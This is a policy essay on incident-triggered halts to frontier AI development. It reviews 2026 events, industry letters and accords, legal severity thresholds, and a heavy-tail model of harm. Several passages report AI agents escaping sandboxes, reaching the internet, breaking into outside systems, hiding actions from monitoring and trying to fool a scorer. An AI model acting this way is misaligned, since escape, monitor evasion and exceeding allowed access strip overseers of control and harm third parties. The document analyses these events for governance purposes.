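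OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the attacking agents escaped from hardened systems, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. After July, OpenAI left a few services connected for purposes such as logging. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg story, the agents found weaknesses in nearly all of them.

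The search was serious, and outsiders can confirm a small part of it. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose developers have since released corrected versions. But if nearly every service had a weakness, the search probably missed others. Blocking internet access should help more than any single repair, as long as the block works.

OpenAI set the condition for resuming and decided for itself that the condition had been met. The public learned of the decision three weeks later. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a separate trial. On October 22 they reported several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

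### How far this was an incident-triggered halt

The two-week pause was an incident-triggered halt in the sense that it probably would not have happened without the incident. OpenAI chose its scope and length once it knew what had happened, rather than by applying a rule. Before July, it had a written commitment to slow down if a model became too capable, but none specifying which training to stop after a break-in. No government ordered it to do anything. Even in the case of Astra, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

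The halt was also small. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests throughout August. The company says the work caused substantial cost and delay, and that monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Still, by September 1 it was planning to release Astra soon.

OpenAI has since adopted something closer to a rule for pausing individual activities. When its monitoring raises the most severe type of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, the responders let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new procedure, they would have had to justify continuing if the alert had counted as severe enough. The procedure applies even if no one has been harmed, but it would stop only one activity at one company. It seems more likely to have caught the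 July attack early than any rule that applies only after someone has been harmed.

Other developers did not stop. On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said in a 186-page report that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards set out there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic's models had recently gained unauthorized access to other systems during testing, after someone gave them an internet connection by mistake. Meta had disclosed a similar case, in which a model under development hacked an outside system after a testing company's error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

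Anthropic's argument has some merit. OpenAI's models had broken through barriers, whereas Anthropic's had used a connection that people had left open, which is easier to fix. But Anthropic's models still took unauthorized actions on other people's systems, which suggests a fault in the models as well as in the test. Anthropic, like OpenAI, was also judging its own safeguards while preparing to sell shares to the public. The two developers reached opposite conclusions in the same week, and no outside body had the authority to examine both sets of evidence and order a stop.

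OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, agreed in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, adding that it might be the last one. The attack was clearly a warning shot for OpenAI, which gave up weeks of training and then removed internet access from its frontier models in training. It was less clearly one for its competitors, which joined OpenAI in signing a public letter about "pacing" the frontier, a term that did not commit any of them to stopping. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend partly on market pressure. Freedman also thought that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without a pause, so the company may have paused partly to keep its staff.

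## The case for waiting for actual harm, and the case against

OpenAI's leaders chose the pauses of 2026 themselves. Stopping every frontier developer at once would take a government order or an agreement among rivals, and either would need much broader support. The main argument for waiting until AI does real harm is that nothing else could create that support. It goes as follows:

1. A halt is costly and coercive. It takes work, profits and possibly new medicines away from people who have broken no law.
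2. A government that imposes such costs owes those people reasons they can check for themselves.
3. Forecasts of catastrophe cannot serve as those reasons, because well-informed people who have seen the same evidence disagree enormously about them.
4. Harm that has already happened can serve, because people who disagree about the future can still agree on a death toll.
5. A halt that follows harm can therefore win consent that a precautionary halt cannot.

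A halt could do great harm by delaying medical advances. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He lost a parent to a disease that became curable a few years later. If his forecast is even roughly right, many people would die because of a year's halt. But the forecast is no easier to check than the forecasts of disaster, so someone who dismisses predicted harms as speculation should discount the predicted cures as well. That leaves lost profits and jobs as the more certain harms of a halt.

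For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had people who were worried about AI debate skeptics. The skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 0.1%, and the worried group's estimate was more than a hundred times higher. A series of escalating AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion in damage would have raised the skeptics' estimate only to 0.25%. They may have assumed that such disasters would provoke a strong response, which would itself reduce the danger. Even so, the result suggests that actual harm may not settle the disagreement about risk.

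Supporters of an incident-triggered halt can win over people who disagree with them about extinction risk. Someone who dismisses the idea that AI could cause human extinction may still want development to stop after an incident kills 100,000 people, to prevent another 100,000 deaths. But a halt won on those grounds will last only as long as people fear a repeat. A convincing fix would end it, even if the more general danger remained.

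The argument for waiting also counts only some people's consent. It considers what developers, investors and patients would accept, because a halt would harm them, but the people who die in the qualifying incident have not agreed to anything either. Governments often tighten rules on cars and medicines only after deaths, but waiting for deaths is harder to defend when the makers of a technology warn of much larger disasters. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

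Another reason to wait is that an early halt might achieve little. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Amodei considers today's models capable enough that an extra year or two of research would make a large difference. This is a good reason to have waited until models became informative, but it does not require waiting until one hurts somebody. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gave investigators plenty to study without injuring anyone.

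### How disasters open the way for policy

Research on past disasters supports part of the argument from consent. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon describes three things that develop largely separately: the problems officials are paying attention to, the proposals specialists have worked out, and the political mood. Occasionally they line up and create what Kingdon calls a policy window, which rarely stays open for long. A disaster can open one by forcing officials to look at a problem, but somebody must have a proposal ready.

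Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studies focusing events. Birkland defines these as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time as the public. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that what followed each disaster depended largely on who had organized beforehand. Earthquakes had a community of scientists and engineers who pressed for better preparation after each one, while hurricanes had no equivalent.

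The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 shows how a disaster can open a window for legislation. Congress had argued for more than a decade over who should pay for oil spills, so drafts and advocates were already there when the tanker ran aground, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The law made shippers liable for more of the damage and required tankers with double hulls, but it did not stop anyone from shipping oil. A halt to frontier development would be a much bigger demand.

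Under Birkland's definition, an event that only reveals a danger can count, which is a problem for anyone who insists on actual harm. The Hugging Face attack arguably met every condition, although it did little damage. The suicides linked to chatbots are far worse, but they fit the definition less well because they were not a single sudden event. If the purpose of waiting is to get a policy window, the amount of harm may matter less than how sudden and visible the event is.

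### Why the warning may not come, or may not help

The best-known critics of waiting are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) answers its title question with "maybe." They want a halt now because they expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to kill everyone.

In their view, an AI capable of doing that would not first make a clumsy attempt that left people time to shut it down. Any disaster that humanity survives would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist built a bioweapon with a model's help, AI companies could argue for faster development because the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could also argue that a smarter model would have noticed the trick.

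This argument assumes a sharp divide between clumsy systems and unstoppable ones, but the events of 2026 make that divide look less sharp. OpenAI's agents were capable enough to organize the Hugging Face attack, and people still managed to shut them down. The attack was a warning about autonomous misbehavior itself, not about an unrelated failing of weak models. The shutdown was a narrow success, though, because it took so long.

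Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies can learn from accidents the way engineers do. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced it to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, and redesigned the spacecraft. When a model misbehaves, they argue, its developer retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside the model. They wrote this in August 2025, and the Hugging Face investigations have since gone further, linking some of the agents' behavior to their training. But those findings did not prevent the September escape, so Yudkowsky and Soares's doubt still looks reasonable.

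Another argument against waiting is that people get used to warning signs. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people said around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. When models did such things in laboratory tests, the response was "a collective shrug." The book rates this as an example of the "Lemoine effect", in which people who have laughed off an early, weak version of an alarm treat a stronger version as old news. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who declared in 2022 that a chatbot was conscious.

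Even careful engineers can get used to warning signs, as happened at NASA. On several space shuttle flights, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time the shuttle returned safely, managers became a little more comfortable with the damage, until a seal failure destroyed the *Challenger* in 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern "normalization of deviance." A severity threshold set high enough to exclude trivial cases could encourage the same habit, because every event below it would be recorded as not requiring a halt.

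Even an enormous shock may change little. Yudkowsky and Soares point to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Despite the possibility that COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak, such research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world in August 2025, though the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

Campaigners for an immediate pause add that the public has to understand an event before it can react to it. In the invented hospital case, early reports would probably blame tired nurses or a labeling error, and each lawyer would favor the explanation that cleared their client. By the time investigators identified the ordering agent as the cause, most people would have accepted another explanation or stopped following the case. The campaigners conclude that persuading people has to come first, whether or not a disaster follows.

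The most serious worry about waiting is that an incident convincing enough to trigger a halt may come too late. Suppose most policymakers would agree to stop only after an AI had taken control of a data center. A system able to do that might also be able to copy itself to other computers, and then a halt on training new models would no longer solve the problem. The more dramatic an act of autonomous misbehavior has to be, the more capable the system behind it must be, and the less likely people are to regain control afterwards. Misuse can be different, because a fairly weak model could help someone kill thousands of people and still be easy to switch off.

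### Smaller events, and a rule agreed beforehand

One reply is that several incidents together could prompt a halt even if no single one would. Kingdon observed that one disaster is often not enough, because people can dismiss one crash as a fluke but will see a pattern in several. Smaller AI incidents could build support in the same way, with each one adding supporters who remember the last. People could equally get used to them, and the difference may depend on whether anyone connects the incidents. Three unexplained incidents are easy to ignore, but the third becomes more alarming if an investigator shows that all three had the same cause.

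A better reply is that most of these objections apply to *hoping* for a warning shot. Yudkowsky and Soares object to waiting unprepared, and they grant that a modest AI disaster could lead to a ban if people in government already wanted one. As a precedent, they cite the attacks of September 11, 2001, which some American officials used to justify an invasion of Iraq they already favored. A rule adopted in advance is a form of preparation because it would specify which events officials should look for and how they should respond, before a disaster occurred that companies might try to explain away.

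However, such a rule would need consent both when lawmakers adopt it and when it takes effect. When they adopt it, no harm has occurred yet, so the legitimacy argument does not help. Skeptics might still agree to the rule, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should expect that a halt only a major disaster can trigger will never happen. Their remaining fear is a false alarm, which is an objection to loose drafting more than to the idea. Consent would be harder to get when the rule takes effect, because companies facing an actual halt would lobby to change it. They would at least have to explain why a condition they had accepted no longer applied.

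### What people asked for in 2026

The response to the Hugging Face attack in the summer and autumn of 2026 showed how far people would go toward a halt after a frightening event that did little damage. Nobody died in the attack, so it is only a partial test and can't show whether deaths would win consent for a halt.

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had more than 1,200 signatures within a day or so, according to Fortune (2026), including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately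 pace" that progress, but they did not ask for a slowdown yet. Some news coverage missed this distinction. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development.

The incident probably brought signatures and attention to an idea that was already in circulation, as Kingdon's account would predict. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, credits the incident for the letter, but the letter does not mention the attack. The article also notes that about two weeks before the letter, when OpenAI had not yet disclosed anything, Google DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, had proposed an American-led international body with the power to slow the whole industry. Support was not unanimous, as Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive,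 called centralized regulation the greater danger on the same day, although Meta's chief scientist had signed.

The debate reached the general public only in September. The immediate cause, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, was an Anthropic employee's public resignation over safety rather than anything an AI system did. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, days after the resignation.

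Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents would attempt. Amodei conceded that the attack had hurt nobody and cost little, but feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei therefore wanted every developer to act as if the attack had happened to it. This reverses the argument for waiting, because it treats a minor incident as sufficient evidence about a far more damaging one.

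The proposal had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training."

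The heads of rival AI companies endorsed the essay within hours. Berkowitz reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised access for outside evaluators, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis agreed too, according to a New York Times story by Isaac (2026), *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Agreeing to a slower pace committed them to little, since nobody had said how slow. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. That motive is possible, and it would be a reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the limits.

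Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, went further than the essay and asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. The government would still be acting on test results, and only against individual models. Outside the industry, Senator Bernie Sanders had called in December 2025 for a moratorium on new data centers, which would limit the supply of computing power but let companies keep training on the chips they had.

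### What anyone agreed to

An executive order of June 2 had already set up a voluntary framework for federal officials to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). Its details were still secret on September 9, when advocacy groups asked the president to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

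On September 29, four days after OpenAI disclosed that another agent had escaped, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu describes a single page calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it created no legally binding rules. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the same event, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

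A series of lesser events did prompt a government response. Within ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, an administration that disliked regulation had brought the main developers together to sign a safety document. This counts against the strongest claims about habituation, since the response to misbehaving agents grew over the summer. It also supports the fear that officials will choose whatever measure is easiest, because the companies kept control of the remedy.

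In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He praised White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and proposed principles for a federal law, including "speed limits" to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But he rejected stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

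| 2026 | Request or agreement | Would frontier training stop? |
|---|---|---|
| July 28: *Pacing the Frontier* | US support for developing the tools to slow progress | No; it would make a later slowdown possible |
| September 12: Amodei | Evaluators inside companies, common standards, limits on the rate of progress, international coordination | No |
| September 12: Heck, for Anthropic | A testing law with power to block unsafe models | Not in general; the power would apply to models that proved unsafe |
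| September 29: White House accord | Voluntary controls, audits and board oversight | No |
| November: Amodei | A federal law with audits, evaluators and speed limits | No; Amodei rejects a pause |

None of these was a proposal to halt development after a defined amount of harm. The House bill on shutting down dangerous models came closer but was still only a bill. If 2026 opened a policy window, advocates of an incident-triggered halt had no finished rule to propose.

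The November elections may have kept political action on AI possible. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. But candidates had campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so the result was hardly a mandate to stop training frontier models.

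Meanwhile, the companies that had endorsed a slower pace kept releasing models. On November 18, roughly seven weeks after Google signed the accord, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks by the count of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI held back one model in September after it fell short in safety tests, Reuters reported, but released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company can release more models while improving each one less, so frequent releases do not prove that nobody slowed down. But no company had said how fast it would otherwise have gone, so outsiders could not tell whether any was keeping its word.

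## How severe a qualifying incident must be

No country has set a level of AI-caused harm that would trigger a halt to frontier development. Several governments have defined severe AI incidents, mostly to decide which ones companies must report, and anyone drafting a threshold for a halt would probably start from those definitions.

### Severity definitions in law and official use

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out five classes of event for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. An "AI incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A "serious AI incident" involves a death or serious harm of one of those kinds. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident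 that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and a "serious AI hazard" is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. The OECD attaches no casualty or dollar figures to these classes and leaves each country to decide what counts as serious.

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in nearly the same terms as the OECD's serious AI incident, and a single death qualifies. Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance that providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the category intended for the most capable models, have a separate reporting duty.

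American states have chosen numbers. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

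- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it

The 50-person figure therefore applies only to the first kind. One injury is enough for the second and third, and deception qualifies even if it hurts nobody.

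The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same figures and four kinds of incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Earlier versions in both states used 100 people instead of 50, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis for California and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) for New York. The legislative findings at the start of California's act give no reason for choosing 50, so the figure looks more like a political compromise than a calculation. New York's act also excludes falls in share prices from the $1 billion, which is sensible because bad news about a large AI company could reduce its market value by that much in an hour without damaging anything.

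| Definition | Least harm that qualifies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI hazard | None; harm need only be plausible | Nothing automatic; countries may use the class for reporting |
| OECD, AI incident | Any injury, or any harm to rights, infrastructure, property, communities or the environment | As above |
| OECD, serious AI incident | One death, or other serious harm | As above |
| OECD, AI disaster | Disruption that may exceed a society's capacity to cope | As above |
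| EU, serious incident | One death, or other serious harm | A report to the authorities |
| California and New York, catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Safety planning beforehand, and a report if the harm occurs |
| California and New York, loss of control or stolen weights | One death or injury | A report |
| California and New York, deception of the developer | None | A report |

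None of these definitions triggers a halt. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) offers no guidance on corrective action after an incident. Perez finds that state AI laws in the United States impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give nobody the power to stop a system. New York's act does forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but an incident that killed a thousand people would only require a report.

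### What the definitions would have caught

In the invented hospital case, the twelve overdose deaths would easily meet Europe's standard but fall short of California's threshold of 50. They might still count in California as a loss of control causing death, though the act does not define "loss of control". Each suicide that families have linked to a chatbot could meet the European standard if investigators confirmed the link. A halt rule with the European threshold might already have stopped frontier development several times.

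The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. Under California law, it could qualify only as deception, and lawyers could argue over whether the exception for tests applies, because OpenAI ran the test to elicit hacking but not an escape from its own sandbox or attempts to fool its scorer.

Whether an incident meets a severity threshold can depend heavily on the threshold's exclusions as well as on the number of deaths. The strike on the school in Minab killed more than 50 people, but California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the strike might not count even if investigators showed that a frontier model had contributed to it.

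Whether a threshold is met also depends on where one incident ends and the next begins, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. If the same ordering agent caused twelve deaths at each of five hospitals in one month, California's threshold would be met only if the authorities treated all 60 deaths as a single incident. A drafter could settle this by adding together all harm from the same technical cause within a fixed period. European rules for banks and other financial firms already require something similar for computer failures, according to Gomez and colleagues.

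The two parts of the American threshold, 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage, may not be equally hard to reach. Treating them as equivalent values each casualty at $20 million, which is not absurd, but some harms are much more expensive than they are deadly. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion in damage, and nobody has shown that it killed anyone. AI agents that are good at hacking would probably cause $1 billion in damage well before they caused 50 casualties.

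### Halting too often, or too late

A low threshold would trigger halts constantly. At least half of the 1,213 incidents in Perez's study date from 2024 or later, a rate of about five a week. If each one halted development until investigators understood it, development would never resume. Supporters of a permanent ban might welcome that, but they would do better to argue for the ban openly.

Counting hazards as qualifying incidents would make the problem worse. The OECD's public monitor of AI events includes an entry titled *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development*. Automated software classed the July 2026 petition as an "AI Hazard", partly because the news article about it mentioned an AI system that had escaped control. The label has no legal effect, but under a rule that halted development after any hazard, the petition could have triggered a halt.

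A high threshold avoids trivial halts, but the first event to cross it may be a disaster. No event since 2023 has clearly met California's 50-person standard. The threshold has arguably worked as intended, since none of those events justified stopping an industry. The lack of halts so far is no evidence that the first qualifying incident will kill 51 people rather than 50,000. The likely death toll depends on how much rarer large harms are than small ones.

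### The chance that the first qualifying incident is a catastrophe

Some quantities, such as height, cluster around an average, and nobody is ten times as tall as an average adult. Others have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than the typical values would suggest. Deaths in wars have a heavy tail because most wars are small compared with the few that account for most of the dead.

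A simple model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If X is the harm an incident does and m is the smallest harm at which the pattern holds, the chance that X reaches some larger amount x is

P(X ≥ x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α is called the tail index, and a lower value means a heavier tail. Incidents that do at least ten times as much harm are a tenth as common if α is 1, and about a third as common if α is 0.5.

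Let S be the severity threshold and C a level of harm from which there is no recovery. The chance that a qualifying incident is already that bad is the chance of reaching C divided by the chance of reaching S. The m cancels, leaving

P(X ≥ C | X ≥ S) = (S/C)^α

Suppose that S is 50 deaths, as in California, and C is 50,000, so S/C is 1/1,000. About 3% of qualifying incidents are then catastrophes by this standard if α is 0.5, and only 0.1% are if α is 1. The values of S, C and α are all illustrative. Countries have recovered from disasters that killed far more than 50,000 people, so C only stands in for the true point of no return, whatever that may be.

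The next table shows other illustrative thresholds, with C still at 50,000 deaths. It counts triggers relative to a threshold of 5,000.

| Threshold S | Catastrophic share, α = 0.5 | Catastrophic share, α = 1 | Relative number of triggers, α = 0.5 | Relative number of triggers, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 deaths | 1% | 0.01% | 32 | 1,000 |
| 50 deaths | 3% | 0.1% | 10 | 100 |
| 500 deaths | 10% | 1% | 3 | 10 |
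| 5,000 deaths | 32% | 10% | 1 | 1 |

With α at 0.5, lowering the threshold from 5,000 deaths to 50 makes triggers ten times as frequent and cuts the share that are catastrophes from about 32% to 3%. The share falls because smaller incidents now trigger a halt too, and the lower threshold does not in itself make catastrophes rarer. It does make a halt more likely to come before the first catastrophe, but whether that prevents the catastrophe depends on what people do during the halt. If they learned nothing and development resumed unchanged each time, the chance of at least one catastrophe among ten qualifying incidents would be about 27%.

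Lowering the threshold adds fewer halts when the tail is heavy. With α at 1, the same cut in the threshold would produce a hundred times as many halts instead of ten, and the danger it guards against would be smaller. Someone who believes that AI harms have a very heavy tail should therefore want a low threshold, while someone who believes that large harms are extremely rare can more reasonably accept a high one.

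The threshold is also a poor guide to how bad a typical qualifying incident would be. In this model, half of all qualifying incidents do at least 2^(1/α) times the threshold harm. If α is 0.5, that is four times the threshold, so if the threshold were 50 deaths, the incident that triggered a halt would typically kill about 200 people.

### Why the true odds could be very different

Nobody knows the tail index, α, for AI. In their research on political violence, Aaron Clauset and colleagues found a tail index of roughly 0.5 for deaths in wars between states and 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks, so the illustrative values are not outlandish. But AI could cause harm in ways that resemble neither war nor terrorism.

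Incident records contain too few large harms to settle the matter soon. Suppose ten incidents had each killed at least 50 people, and statisticians used them to estimate α at 0.5. The usual margin of error would put α anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, which corresponds to a catastrophic share anywhere from about 25% down to 0.4%. Hundreds or thousands of people would have died before the record held enough incidents for a good estimate.

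Expert judgment could fill some of the gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 types of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts on average saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues did not ask what fraction of smaller incidents would turn out that badly, so these figures do not estimate the catastrophic share. They also warn that the answers express beliefs rather than measured frequencies. Still, few of these experts would presumably accept a threshold based on the assumption that the largest harms are negligibly rare.

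The model also holds the danger constant, although AI systems are improving. If better systems made every harm twice as large, qualifying incidents and catastrophes would both become more frequent, but the share of qualifying incidents that are catastrophic would stay the same. If they made the tail heavier, lowering α from 1 to 0.5, that share would rise about thirtyfold. Records from weaker systems would not reveal this change in advance, because a system that cannot design a pathogen will never be recorded as the cause of a pandemic.

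The model would have a more basic flaw if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that little separates clumsy AI systems from unstoppable ones. In that case, there would be no mid-sized incidents on record, and no smooth curve would describe the danger. A threshold set between minor and catastrophic incidents would be useless, and a lower one would help only if people drew the right lesson from the clumsy systems. The model cannot show that any threshold is safe, so it is best used to compare thresholds under stated assumptions.

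### Graded scales

A rule can use several severity levels instead of a single threshold. Nuclear regulators have done this since 1990 with the seven-level International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with Chernobyl and Fukushima both at level 7. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below, so the scale suits harms where a few events are far worse than the rest.

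The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is meant to explain events to the public, and no rating on it requires a reactor to shut down. Final ratings can also take weeks. Japan's authorities provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 on March 12, 2011, then raised it to 5 on March 18 and to 7 on April 12. If a halt had depended on a level 7 rating, it would have begun a month after the reactors failed.

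Similar scales for AI already exist, though none has legal force. The one in Saeri and colleagues' survey runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). "Substantial" physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties, while "severe" harm extends to a million deaths. A category that broad may be adequate for a survey, but a halt rule could hardly prescribe the same response to 200 deaths and 900,000.

Gomez and colleagues' framework for international responses sorts events into three outcomes: discard, alert and escalate. When a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work, the incident rated only an alert under the framework. One weakness of the framework's severity scale is that it has no way to combine scores across categories. Grok's sexualized images and the psychological harm linked to chatbots each scored 3 out of 5 in several categories, but neither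 reached 4 in any. A severity threshold that counts only deaths and dollars would be even worse at capturing harm spread across categories.

A graded halt could reserve the most expensive response for the worst events. The following version is invented, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Level | Damage | Or loss of control | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One death, or $10 million | Agents reach the internet without permission | Outside investigators examine the model; work continues |
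| 2 | Ten deaths, or $100 million | Agents break into an outsider's systems | The developer stops training and using that model |
| 3 | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion | The developer cannot stop its agents within a day | Every developer stops work on models at least as capable |

If α is 0.5 and C is 50,000 deaths, the first event to reach level 1 through deaths has about a 0.4% chance of already being a catastrophe, compared with 3% for level 3. Investigators would therefore nearly always be able to examine the problem before it caused a catastrophe, and a false alarm at level 1 would lead to an investigation rather than the loss of an industry's output.

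The disadvantage is that the company can dispute every boundary. A developer facing level 3 would argue for level 2, and officials who feared the consequences of a general halt might readily agree. Frequent level 1 events could also come to seem routine, as seal damage did at NASA before *Challenger*. A partial remedy is to move a developer to level 2 automatically after a third level 1 event with the same cause.

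### Counting loss of control as well as damage

A death toll is a particularly poor measure of autonomous misbehavior. If agents were gradually taking over computers, the point of no return might come when nobody could shut them down, and the death toll could still be zero. The heavy-tail model would not help, because it assumes that smaller harms of the same kind come first.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates events by damage to the barriers that contain radiation and by failures of safety systems, as well as by harm to people and the environment. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 is rated level 5 because much of the reactor's core melted, although nobody has shown that the accident killed anyone. Reporting rules can cover even less severe incidents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes an American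 nuclear utility that notified regulators in 2024 because a containment system was inoperable for eight hours. The escape of an organism from a laboratory's containment is also reportable, even if nobody comes close to falling ill.

Some AI rules have begun to cover incidents that need not have caused harm. California's fourth kind of critical safety incident requires no damage. A European reporting template for general-purpose models, described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, alongside deaths. Gomez and colleagues' framework calls for immediate escalation if a developer loses control of a model, even if no one has confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues borrowed the idea from international health rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

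An early draft from the New York State Senate would have covered more incidents than the final act. It applied to certain events, including some autonomous behavior by a frontier model, if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". But people who disagree about AI risk would also disagree about what such evidence shows.

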